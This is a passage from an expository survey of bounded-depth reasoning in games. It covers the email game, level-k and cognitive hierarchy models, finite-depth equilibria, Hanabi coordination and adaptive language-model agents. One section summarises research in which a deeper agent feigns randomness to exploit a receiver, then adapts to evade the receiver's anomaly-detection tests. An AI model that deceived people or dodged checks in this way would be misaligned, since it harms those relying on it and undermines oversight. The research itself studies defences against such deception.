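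Only the first general learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, the first general's computer emails the second general's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each general then sees how many emails their own computer sent and decides.

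If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, the computers send an average of 100 emails when the enemy is weak, so both generals usually know it is weak, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers. Rubinstein proved that they should still never attack.

1. A first general whose computer sent nothing knows that the enemy is strong and holds back.
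2. A second general whose computer sent nothing thinks that the enemy is strong with probability 0.99 and also holds back.
3. A first general whose computer sent one email got no reply. Either that email or its confirmation went missing. The first possibility is slightly more likely, with a probability of 1/(2 − ε) = 0.5025, and in that case the second general holds back. Attacking therefore earns at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 = −0.51.
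4. A second general whose computer sent one email has the same odds of facing a first general whose computer sent only one, who holds back by step 3. The second general should therefore hold back too.

The argument continues in the same way for every number of emails. A modeller who traced the generals' knowledge through fifty layers, or even a thousand, and assumed common knowledge from there on would conclude that a joint attack is possible, although the full chain rules it out.

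Rubinstein doubted that real generals would behave like this. In a passage that Strzalecki quotes, he suggests that the paradox arises because "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning".

Strzalecki assumes that the generals reason to a limited depth and that level 0 always attacks. Under the level-k rule, a first general at level k attacks if their computer sent more than k/2 emails, and a second general attacks if theirs sent more than (k − 1)/2. A first general at level 10 therefore needs at least six emails to attack. Generals at any given level attack if enough emails are sent, but for any given number of emails, those at a high enough level hold back, as they do in equilibrium. Deep level-k reasoning approximates the fixed point only if the level is high relative to the number of emails.

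In the cognitive hierarchy, no level needs more than a certain number of emails before attacking. Attacking is worthwhile if the other general holds back with probability below one third. With τ = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, a very high-level first general whose computer sent one email puts that probability at 0.39 and holds back. A very high-level second general in the same position puts it at only 0.10, because first generals at levels 1 and 2 attack after one email and level 0 always attacks. Second generals at every level therefore attack after one email, and first generals, who can foresee this, attack after two.

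Strzalecki proves that some fixed number of emails is enough for generals at every level to coordinate, provided that deeper players keep enough of their belief on levels well below their own. This holds even if up to a third of the generals can reason without limit, as long as they know how many others can't. A bound on reasoning is not enough by itself to produce early coordination, because a level-k first general at level 1,000 has a bound but still needs 501 emails.

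The result also depends heavily on level 0. If level 0 attacks half the time, attacking earns a level-1 general at most −0.5, so level 1 holds back, and so do all higher levels. The usual random level 0 removes the attack that Strzalecki's model was meant to explain, at least with these payoffs. Strzalecki replies that setting the loss slightly below the gain restores the attack and leaves Rubinstein's result intact. Another option is a level 0 that holds back for the first few emails and attacks after that.

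People seem to begin like players of limited depth and then move toward equilibrium. Strzalecki cites an experiment that Colin Camerer described in 2003, in which people repeatedly played an email game with new partners and a cap on the number of messages. In the early rounds, everyone attacked after six or more messages. With repetition, people required more and more messages before attacking, until the number they required exceeded the cap. They may have learned that others reasoned more deeply than they had thought, or they may have had more time to work through the game themselves.

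If the generals met face to face, they would not need the emails. Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, observes that when two people make eye contact, each believes that they have made it, believes that the other believes this, and so on, without working through the layers. In Kets's model, players of finite depth can hold all these beliefs because a single public event implies them. The same players may be unable to form any belief about what Bob thinks Ann thinks a good is worth, because no public event settles it.

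### When distant beliefs fade

In the email game, a tiny change in a general's beliefs can switch the best response from holding back to attacking. *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2006) studies games without such jumps. Its condition, *global stability under uncertainty*, is that when a player's beliefs about the others' actions change, the player's best response changes by at most b times as much, where b is a constant below 1.

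If two types of a player have the same beliefs up to order k, their equilibrium actions differ by at most b^k·D, where D is the largest difference between any two equilibrium actions of a player. To see why, suppose that Ann's beliefs change only above order k. From her point of view, Bob's beliefs then change only above order k − 1. If that can change Bob's action by at most Δ, it can change her best response by at most bΔ, so the effect shrinks by a factor of b at every order.

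Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with two firms that produce the same good at no cost. The price is θ minus their total output, and the firms may be unsure of the demand parameter θ. A firm's best output is half of what it expects θ to be, minus half of what it expects its rival to produce. The rival follows the same rule, and substituting one rule into the other repeatedly gives

q = E₁/2 − E₂/4 + E₃/8 − E₄/16 + …,

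where E₁ is the firm's expectation of θ, E₂ is its expectation of the rival's expectation, and so on. Because output is always between 0 and 1, stopping after k terms leaves an error of at most 1/2^k. If all the expectations are 0.9, the successive totals are 0.45, 0.225, 0.3375 and 0.281, and they approach the equilibrium output of 0.3. A level-k firm would choose the same outputs if level 0 produced nothing, so in this game, cutting off the beliefs and cutting off the reasoning come to the same thing.

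A value of b close to 1 is of little practical help, because reducing the error to 1 percent of D takes 459 orders of belief when b is 0.99, compared with 7 when b is 0.5.

If b is above 1, the contributions of successive orders can add up to a finite total that is still sensitive to errors in the assumed higher-order expectations. In a second example, each player sees a noisy signal of θ, and the best response is the expected value of θ plus b times the other player's expected action. The kth-order expectation of θ is v^k times the player's signal, where v is between 0 and 1 and rises with the signal's accuracy. With b = 1.5 and v = 0.5, the contributions of successive orders shrink by a quarter each time and add up to twice the signal. They shrink only because the model assumes that higher-order expectations fade faster than the powers of b grow. If the players' actual fourth-order expectation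 differs from the assumed one, the predicted action is off by b³, or about 3.4, times the difference.

The guessing game passes the same slope test, because the rule of naming two thirds of the expected average has a slope of 2/3. The logit response in matching pennies has a slope of at most λ/2, which is below 1 exactly when λ is below 2. Exact best responses in matching pennies fail the test because they jump from one side to the other, so no b below 1 can bound their slope. Coordination problems such as the corridor fail for the same reason.

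Without some such condition, predictions are much less robust. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, describes another result by Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), who found that only very weak predictions in static games survive small changes in high-order beliefs. These are the predictions of a version of rationalizability for games with incomplete information. Penta notes that this result assumes players have no information about payoffs, which is unnatural in many settings, and characterises the robust predictions without that assumption.

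### Equilibrium between players of finite depth

A modeller might try to keep equilibrium but limit the depth of each player's beliefs. Kets does this by limiting which of the other player's types a player can tell apart. In Harsanyi's framework, Ann's type assigns a probability to each of Bob's types, but in a finite-depth type space it may assign probabilities only to groups of them. If Ann has depth 2, she can tell two of Bob's types apart when they hold different beliefs about the payoffs, but not when they differ only in what they believe about her beliefs.

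In equilibrium, each type's action must then be a best response, as usual, and each type must also be able to calculate its expected payoffs given the other player's strategy. Kets calls a strategy that allows this calculation *comprehensible*. Comprehensibility causes no difficulty in Harsanyi's framework, but requiring it at finite depth can rule out equilibria.

One of Kets's examples has two main actions, A and B. Depending on the state of the world, A is best whatever the other player does, B is best whatever the other player does, the players gain by matching, or they gain by differing. Suppose Bob is sure that they gain by matching. If he thinks Ann is sure that A is best, he expects A and plays A. If he thinks she is sure that B is best, he plays B. Now suppose Ann is in fact sure that they gain by differing, and is also sure that Bob is sure they gain by matching. To choose, she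 has to know which action Bob expects from her. At depth 2 she has no belief about that, so she cannot calculate the payoff of either action.

The players also have a third action, C, which pays each of them 1 in every state if both choose it. Everyone choosing C is an equilibrium at depth 2 because Ann doesn't need to tell Bob's types apart if they all do the same thing. With unlimited depth, there is also a second equilibrium, in which the types play A and B as described and Ann responds to what Bob's type does. Without C, the depth-2 players have no equilibrium, but players of unlimited depth still have one.

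Kets proves that this pattern is general. When a finite-depth type space is extended to unlimited depth in a way that keeps its lower-order beliefs and makes them common belief, every equilibrium of the original is also an equilibrium of the extension. But for every such extension, some game has an equilibrium that the finite-depth players cannot play. This holds even when the first k orders of belief determine all the rest, because types in the extension can still reason about the higher orders. Equilibrium at finite depth is therefore more restrictive than ordinary equilibrium, so cutting off the higher-order beliefs does more than introduce a small error.

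A real Ann might not be stuck. She could guess that Bob is equally likely to play A or B and respond to that, much as a level-1 player does. Kets accepts that non-equilibrium behaviour may be the more reasonable assumption where no equilibrium exists. A level-0 model gives Ann the forecast she lacks, though it may be wrong.

*Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types* (Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, 2016) extends Kets's approach to Markov games, in which the players act repeatedly and their actions change the state of the world. In its example, a robot and a human collect food. One item takes both of them to lift, but the robot doesn't know whether the human dislikes working with robots. Both players see the current state and each other's last action, and use Bayes's rule to revise their beliefs about each other's types.

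Their solution is a *Markov-perfect finite-level equilibrium*. Each strategy depends on the current state, the player's type and the number of steps left. It must be comprehensible to the other player at every step and optimal from every point in the game. An interactive POMDP agent responds to its own beliefs about the other agent, but these players must also be in equilibrium with each other. To find such strategies, a program lists the comprehensible ones, restricts probabilities to a grid of values, and keeps the combinations in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, though sometimes there are none.

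*On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*, a fuller version of the work, reports a test in which two agents share a communication channel for two steps. The program found three equilibria without randomisation at depth 1 and six with unlimited depth, including the original three. When it also accepted strategies within 0.33 of optimal, it found 17 at depth 1 and 36 with unlimited depth.

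Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect the two sets to coincide as depth increases, because deeper players can draw finer distinctions between types. They leave this as a hypothesis, and their experiments use only depth 1. Even if it holds for each game, no single finite depth is enough for all games, because Kets's theorem gives a counterexample at every depth.

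## What a wrong assumption about the other agent costs

A level-k player, an equilibrium player and a forecaster each respond to an assumed opponent. If the real opponent is different, the loss depends on both the game and the size of the error.

The table gives the results for players of different depths in two games. In the two-thirds guessing game, the player joins a large crowd of level-1 players. The crowd guesses 33.3, so the target is 22.2, and any guess less than 11.1 away from the target beats the crowd. In matching pennies, the player is a mismatcher facing a level-1 matcher. Level 0 is assumed to show heads in both roles, so the matcher always shows heads.

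| Player | Guess | Distance from target | Result in the guessing game | Result as mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 11.1 | ties with the crowd | always wins |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 0 | wins | always wins |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 7.4 | wins | always loses |
| Level 4 | 9.9 | 12.3 | loses | always loses |
| Level 5 | 6.6 | 15.6 | loses | always wins |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 22.2 | loses | wins half the time |

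In the guessing game, a player who reasons one step too far still wins, because the prize goes to the closest guess. Each further step takes the guess farther from the target, and the equilibrium player misses by twice as much as the crowd does. In matching pennies, where the replies repeat every four levels, a player who reasons one step too far loses every round, but a player who reasons three steps too far loses none. The equilibrium player wins half the rounds against any opponent, while a player who predicted this opponent correctly would win them all.

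A cognitive hierarchy player is safer against the level-1 crowd. If players average 1.5 steps of reasoning, those at level 2 and above guess between 22.3 and 26.7, so all of them beat that crowd. They would lose to a level-4 crowd, which guesses 9.9, because they expect many level-0 players.

A small error in depth can also earn a player less than ignoring the opponent. In Zhang and Sarkar's version of the 11–20 game, players receive the amount they ask for, from 50 to 70, plus a bonus of 24 if they ask for exactly 2 less than the opponent. Against an opponent who asks for 60, the best request is 58, which earns 82. A player who reasons one level too few or too many asks for 60 or 56 and gets no bonus, while someone who ignores the opponent and asks for 70 earns 70. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped one step short against deeper opponents, it earned less than it would have by asking for 70.

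### The right depth with the wrong level 0

A player can judge the opponent's depth correctly and still lose by assuming the wrong level-0 behavior. In the guessing game, this error shrinks with each step of reasoning. Suppose a level-1 crowd expects level 0 to average 60, while a level-2 player thinks the crowd expects 50. The crowd names 40, the target is 26.7 and the player names 22.2. The error has shrunk from 10 to 4.4, which is small enough to win. At level 10, it would be less than 0.2.

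In matching pennies, the error does not shrink. A level-1 matcher who expects a level-0 mismatcher to show tails will also show tails. If a level-2 mismatcher assumes the matcher expects heads, it predicts that the matcher will show heads, so it shows tails and loses every round, even though it is right about the matcher's depth.

In a cooperative game, the description of level 0 can decide whether two players of equal depth succeed, even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the two people passing in a corridor are walking east and west. If a level-0 person keeps to their own left, the best response is also to keep left, so the two pass each other whatever their levels. If a level-0 person takes the north side, a level-1 person takes the south side, a level-2 person takes the north side, and so on. Two people at the same level then always collide, while two people one level apart always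 pass.

### What each extra level wins

Real opponents also learn, so the harm from an error depends on how quickly each side corrects it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents that played the same opponent repeatedly. They call the levels "orders of theory of mind". Their level-0 agent forecasts the opponent's next move by fictitious play, with more weight on recent moves. A level-1 agent puts itself in the opponent's place and works out what a level-0 agent would do there. Each higher level adds another prediction of this kind.

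An agent can act below its highest level, so a level-3 agent can play like a level-1 agent when that works better. The agent tracks how well each level predicts the opponent, and gains confidence in a higher level only when that level is right and the lower ones are wrong.

The researchers used four zero-sum games:

- **Rock–paper–scissors**, with its usual three actions.
- **Elemental rock–paper–scissors**, with five actions, each beaten by exactly one other.
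- **Rock–paper–scissors–lizard–Spock**, with five actions, each beaten by two others.
- **Limited Bidding**, in which each player has tokens worth 1 to 5. In each of five rounds, both players bid a token they have not yet used, and the higher one wins.

Each agent played an opponent one level below it, in runs of 20 games, or 50 for Limited Bidding. The experiments also varied each agent's learning speed, which runs from 0 for an agent that never changes its beliefs to 1 for one that considers only the last move.

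In rock–paper–scissors, a level-1 agent with a learning speed above 0.1 beat a level-0 opponent on average, and won almost every round when both learned quickly. A forecaster that adapts fast is easy to predict for an agent that knows its method. Level 2 beat level 1 by slightly less, and level 3 beat level 2 by only a small margin and sometimes lost. Between levels 4 and 3, the faster learner tended to win. In the elemental version, having more actions did not restore the higher levels' advantage.

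Limited Bidding gave a similar result. On a scale from −1 to 1, level 2's average score against level 1 was 0.13 lower than level 1's against level 0. Level 3 averaged more than 0.1 against level 2 only when the opponent did not learn, and level 4 had no advantage over level 3.

De Weerd and colleagues explain the decline by following a level-3 agent and its level-2 opponent through a match.

1. Both begin by forecasting from past moves. Each notices that its level-1 predictions are correct and starts to play at level 1.
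2. Now the level-2 predictions are correct, so both move up to level 2.
3. The level-2 agent cannot represent an opponent at its own level. All its predictions fail, and it returns to forecasting from past moves.
4. The level-3 agent tries to exploit this by playing at level 1. The level-2 agent can recognise level-1 play, so it regains confidence and moves up again.

The shallower agent abandons a model of its opponent when that model fails, so its strategy keeps changing and is hard to predict. This is why a third level of reasoning gains little. Against an opponent that stayed at level 2, a level-3 agent with accurate beliefs could win every round of rock–paper–scissors.

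The simulations also test the effect of a wrong model of level 0 separately from an error in depth. Each agent assumes that its opponent learns at the same speed as it does, so a level-1 agent often has the right depth but the wrong model of level 0. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, this error lowered level 1's score only slightly. In Limited Bidding, level 1 did better when the speeds matched, but its average score against level 0 was still positive whenever its own learning speed was above 0.08. The error lowered level 1's score more in the lizard–Spock version, especially when the level-0 opponent had a learning speed of 1. That opponent has two equally good replies to the last move and picks one at random, while a level-1 agent with a lower learning speed expects a single reply and is wrong about half the time.

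*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by the same three researchers, reports a similar pattern in trading. Level-1 reasoning helped agents make better trades, and level-2 reasoning helped further because agents considered the competing offers others might make. Returns appeared to diminish above level 2.

### What equilibrium play gives up

Randomising guarantees an average score of zero in all four games but, as in matching pennies, gains nothing from predictable opponents. De Weerd and colleagues report that the random strategy gets only an average score in rock–paper–scissors programming competitions, because stronger programs gain points from weaker, predictable ones. The winner of the first international competition, in 2000, looked for regularities in its opponents' play and allowed for them doing the same to it.

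A player can depart only slightly from equilibrium, but as the departure grows, the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. Suppose a mismatcher in matching pennies shows tails with probability 0.6. It wins 60 percent of rounds against a matcher who always shows heads, and 40 percent against one who always shows tails. If it shows tails every time, it wins every round against the first matcher and none against the second. Favoring tails helps on average only if the matcher is more likely to show heads.

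An agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without modelling its reasoning. In experiments with rock-paper-scissors, de Weerd and colleagues found that an agent seemed to gain more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its beliefs. In Limited Bidding, where players must plan over several rounds, modelling beliefs brought benefits that memory alone did not.

### Deception by a deeper player

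A shallow agent is easier to exploit if it never abandons a failing model. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens with interactive POMDPs. In the paper's main example, a sender has one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. Both keep their shares if the receiver accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything.

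The levels start at −1, where the sender doesn't model the receiver. This sender comes in three types. One makes offers at random. The other two start with very low offers and raise them after rejections, until they reach the smallest share they are willing to keep, either 0.1 or 0.5. A level 0 receiver tries to work out which type it faces. It rejects low offers from a sender that will raise them, but accepts anything from a random sender, because rejecting an offer would not improve the next one.

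A level-1 sender can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which makes the receiver think the sender is random, and then cuts its offers sharply. One offer can be enough to change the receiver's mind. Suppose the receiver considers the three types equally likely and assumes that the two calculating types choose by a logit response with precision 10. Each of those types would open with an offer of 0.5 about 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random sender. After seeing that offer, the receiver puts the probability of a random sender at 91 percent.

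The low offers that follow do not correct the receiver's mistake. Under the random hypothesis, every sequence of a given length is equally likely, so a long run of low offers is as probable as a varied sequence of the same length. In the simulations, the receiver continued to believe for all 12 rounds that the sender was random. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold. The receiver's prior contained no level-1 senders, so it lacked a grain of truth.

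Alon and colleagues therefore give the receiver two tests that do not require it to understand the deception. For each type it can represent, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers and compares them with what it has seen.

- The *typicality test* checks whether the real sequence looks like the simulated ones. One version compresses each sequence with gzip, a standard file-compression program. A sequence with many repeated offers compresses too well to be typical of a random sender.
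- The *reward test* checks whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range that it would expect from that type.

Once a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If no type remains, the receiver stops using its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy. In this game, it rejects every later offer, which costs both players money. In a zero-sum game, it would instead use minimax, which protects against the most harmful opponent and gives the same guarantee as equilibrium play.

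The deeper sender can foresee the switch, so it changes its behaviour before the receiver carries out the threat. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total near the expected level. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

The remedy also has drawbacks. With strict tests, the receiver can mistake a genuinely random sender for a deceiver and reject all further offers, although the random sender would have continued to make good ones. Some test settings also cut the receiver's earnings against a level-1 sender by more than half, and no setting was best against every type of sender. A deeper opponent that knows the tests can predict when they will fail and take as much as possible before then.

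A failed test also doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Alon and colleagues assume that a mismatch comes only from the other agent's depth of reasoning, but they acknowledge that wrong beliefs about level −1 or about the sender's preferences could also produce one. Even an unexpectedly generous sender can fail the reward test. Permanent rejection is reasonable against a deceiver, but it does needless damage when the mismatch comes from a harmless mistake in the model.

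### Partners who have never met

In cooperative games, the main danger is that two well-meaning agents misunderstand each other. Equilibrium reasoning prevents this only if both agents settle on the same equilibrium, which a shared reflective oracle ensures by assumption. Otherwise, one may keep left while the other keeps right, as in the corridor example.

The card game Hanabi is a harder version of this problem. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and must together build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can give a limited number of hints about colours or numbers. Teams that train together often develop private conventions for what a hint means. For example, one team may hint "3" to tell a partner to play a red 3, while another would hint "red".

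In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid such conventions by starting from a level 0 that plays random legal moves. Its moves carry no hidden message, so level 1 has to rely on what the hints literally reveal. Each higher level learns to play well with the level below. If every level had one exact best response, independently trained agents would end up with the same policies because they share a level 0.

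In practice, the order of training made a large difference. In *sequential* training, the program trains one level for 24 hours, freezes it and starts the next. The level-5 agent trained this way scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs. It made enough bad plays to lose all its points in about 20 percent of games with those unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.4 percent with its training partner. The unfamiliar partners had the expected depth and the same level 0, but the agent had learned to rely on the habits of the specific level-4 policy it trained with.

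In *synchronous* training, all the levels learn at the same time for 24 hours and periodically exchange their latest policies through a central server. Each level's partner therefore keeps changing and plays almost at random early on, so the level cannot rely much on any one habit. After this training, the level-5 agent scored 23.5 with its training partner and 23.2 with level-4 agents from other runs.

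Cui and colleagues trained one more agent alongside the levels, as a best response to the whole hierarchy, with most weight on the top two levels. This agent plays in the final tests. Because it trained with partners of several depths, it can adjust to a new partner during a game.

The table gives average scores. "Other runs" are agents trained by the same method with a different random seed. Color Bot favours hints about colours, Rank Bot favours hints about numbers, and Clone Bot learned to imitate human players from about 209,000 recorded games.

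| Method | Copy of itself | Other runs | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential levels | 17.0 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Synchronous levels | 22.3 | 22.1 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Synchronous levels with best response | 23.4 | 23.3 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| Synchronous cognitive hierarchy | 21.7 | 21.4 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 4.1 | not reported | 8.6 |
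| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

The clearest case of miscoordination comes from Other-Play, a method that prevents agents from relying on arbitrary differences between equivalent labels, such as which colour is which. Its agents still develop a convention of hinting numbers. They score 24.1 with copies of themselves but 4.1 with Color Bot. Both agents can play the game well, but they interpret hints differently.

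Adding the best response improved on synchronous levels with every partner, though by at most 1.2 points. The cognitive hierarchy did worse than the level-k version, even though it trains with a wider range of levels. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the many low-level partners in the mixture, who give unreliable hints, so the agent learns to expect less from hints.

When Cui and colleagues published these results, off-belief learning already scored higher with other runs and with Color Bot, but it requires access to the game simulator during training. Their own method scored highest with Rank Bot and Clone Bot. It still scored nearly 7 points lower with Clone Bot, which only imitates human play, than with a copy of itself. All the runs started from the same random level 0, so the scores do not measure how many points agents would lose if their level 0s differed.

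### Adapting to the partner's level

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can try to infer the partner's depth. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first tested language-model agents whose depth was fixed. A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment, and level-1 and level-2 agents follow the level-k rule.

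In one game, two agents each choose A or B and earn 5 points if they choose differently. In the others, they must reach separate goals on a grid without blocking each other, or cook and deliver soup in the video game Overcooked. The table gives the range of average results, where more points or fewer steps are better. A run that reaches the limit of 30 steps on the grids or 100 in Overcooked counts as a failure.

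| Pair | A or B, last move visible | A or B, totals visible | Wide grid | Narrow grid | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level apart | 75 points | 75 points | 5.9–6.1 steps | 7.1–8.1 steps | 43.8–51.0 steps |
| Same level or two apart | 0 points | 0–22 points | 23.4–30 steps | 29.9–30 steps | 83.5–100 steps |

Agents one level apart coordinated well even though one of them could have the wrong model of the other. When a level-1 agent meets a level-2 agent, the level-1 agent wrongly believes that its partner is at level 0. The level-2 agent correctly believes that its partner is at level 1 and chooses its action accordingly. Both earn the reward, because one correct prediction is enough for them to coordinate. Two agents at the same level are both wrong about each other, and more reasoning by both does not help.

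Mu and colleagues describe these pairs as aligned or misaligned in depth, but in the A-or-B game two agents coordinate if their depths differ by any odd number, because the levels alternate between A and B. If level 0 chooses A, level 1 chooses B, level 2 chooses A and level 3 would choose B. Levels 0 and 3 would therefore coordinate despite being three levels apart.

Their adaptive agent keeps three simulated partners, at levels 0, 1 and 2. In every round, each simulated partner predicts the real partner's action. The agent chooses one of these predictions, plays the action that fits it, and then checks which predictions were right. Mu and colleagues use two rules for choosing:

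- *Follow-the-Leader* uses the level with the fewest mistakes so far, which suits a partner of fixed depth.
- *Hedge* gives each level a weight, multiplies it by about 0.37 after each mistake, and picks a level at random in proportion to the weights. It is better suited to a partner whose behaviour changes.

If level 1 has been right in each of the first three rounds and the other two levels have been wrong each time, Hedge picks level 1 with probability 0.91. Mu and colleagues report that the adaptive agent coordinated robustly with different types of partner. But as in Alon and colleagues' model, the agent can only choose among the levels it simulates. If none of them resembles the partner, Hedge picks the least inaccurate one.

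A fixed scoring rule may be more reliable than leaving the whole inference to a language model. When Zhang and Sarkar gave models a record of a level-0 opponent's moves, the models generally identified the opponent correctly but then reasoned several steps past the best response. At the other end of the range, where the best response was an extreme action, they also tended to identify the opponent correctly but played the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials.

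Two adaptive agents can still fail to coordinate. Suppose both use Follow-the-Leader in the A-or-B game, choose the lowest level when there is a tie, and expect A from levels 0 and 2 and B from level 1. In the first round, both expect A and choose B. Level 1 now has the best record, so in the second round both expect B and choose A. All three levels then have one mistake each, and the cycle starts again. The agents never earn a point because they always make the same choice. With Hedge, their random draws will eventually lead them to choose differently. Each then gains confidence in the prediction that was correct, so they are more likely to choose differently again.
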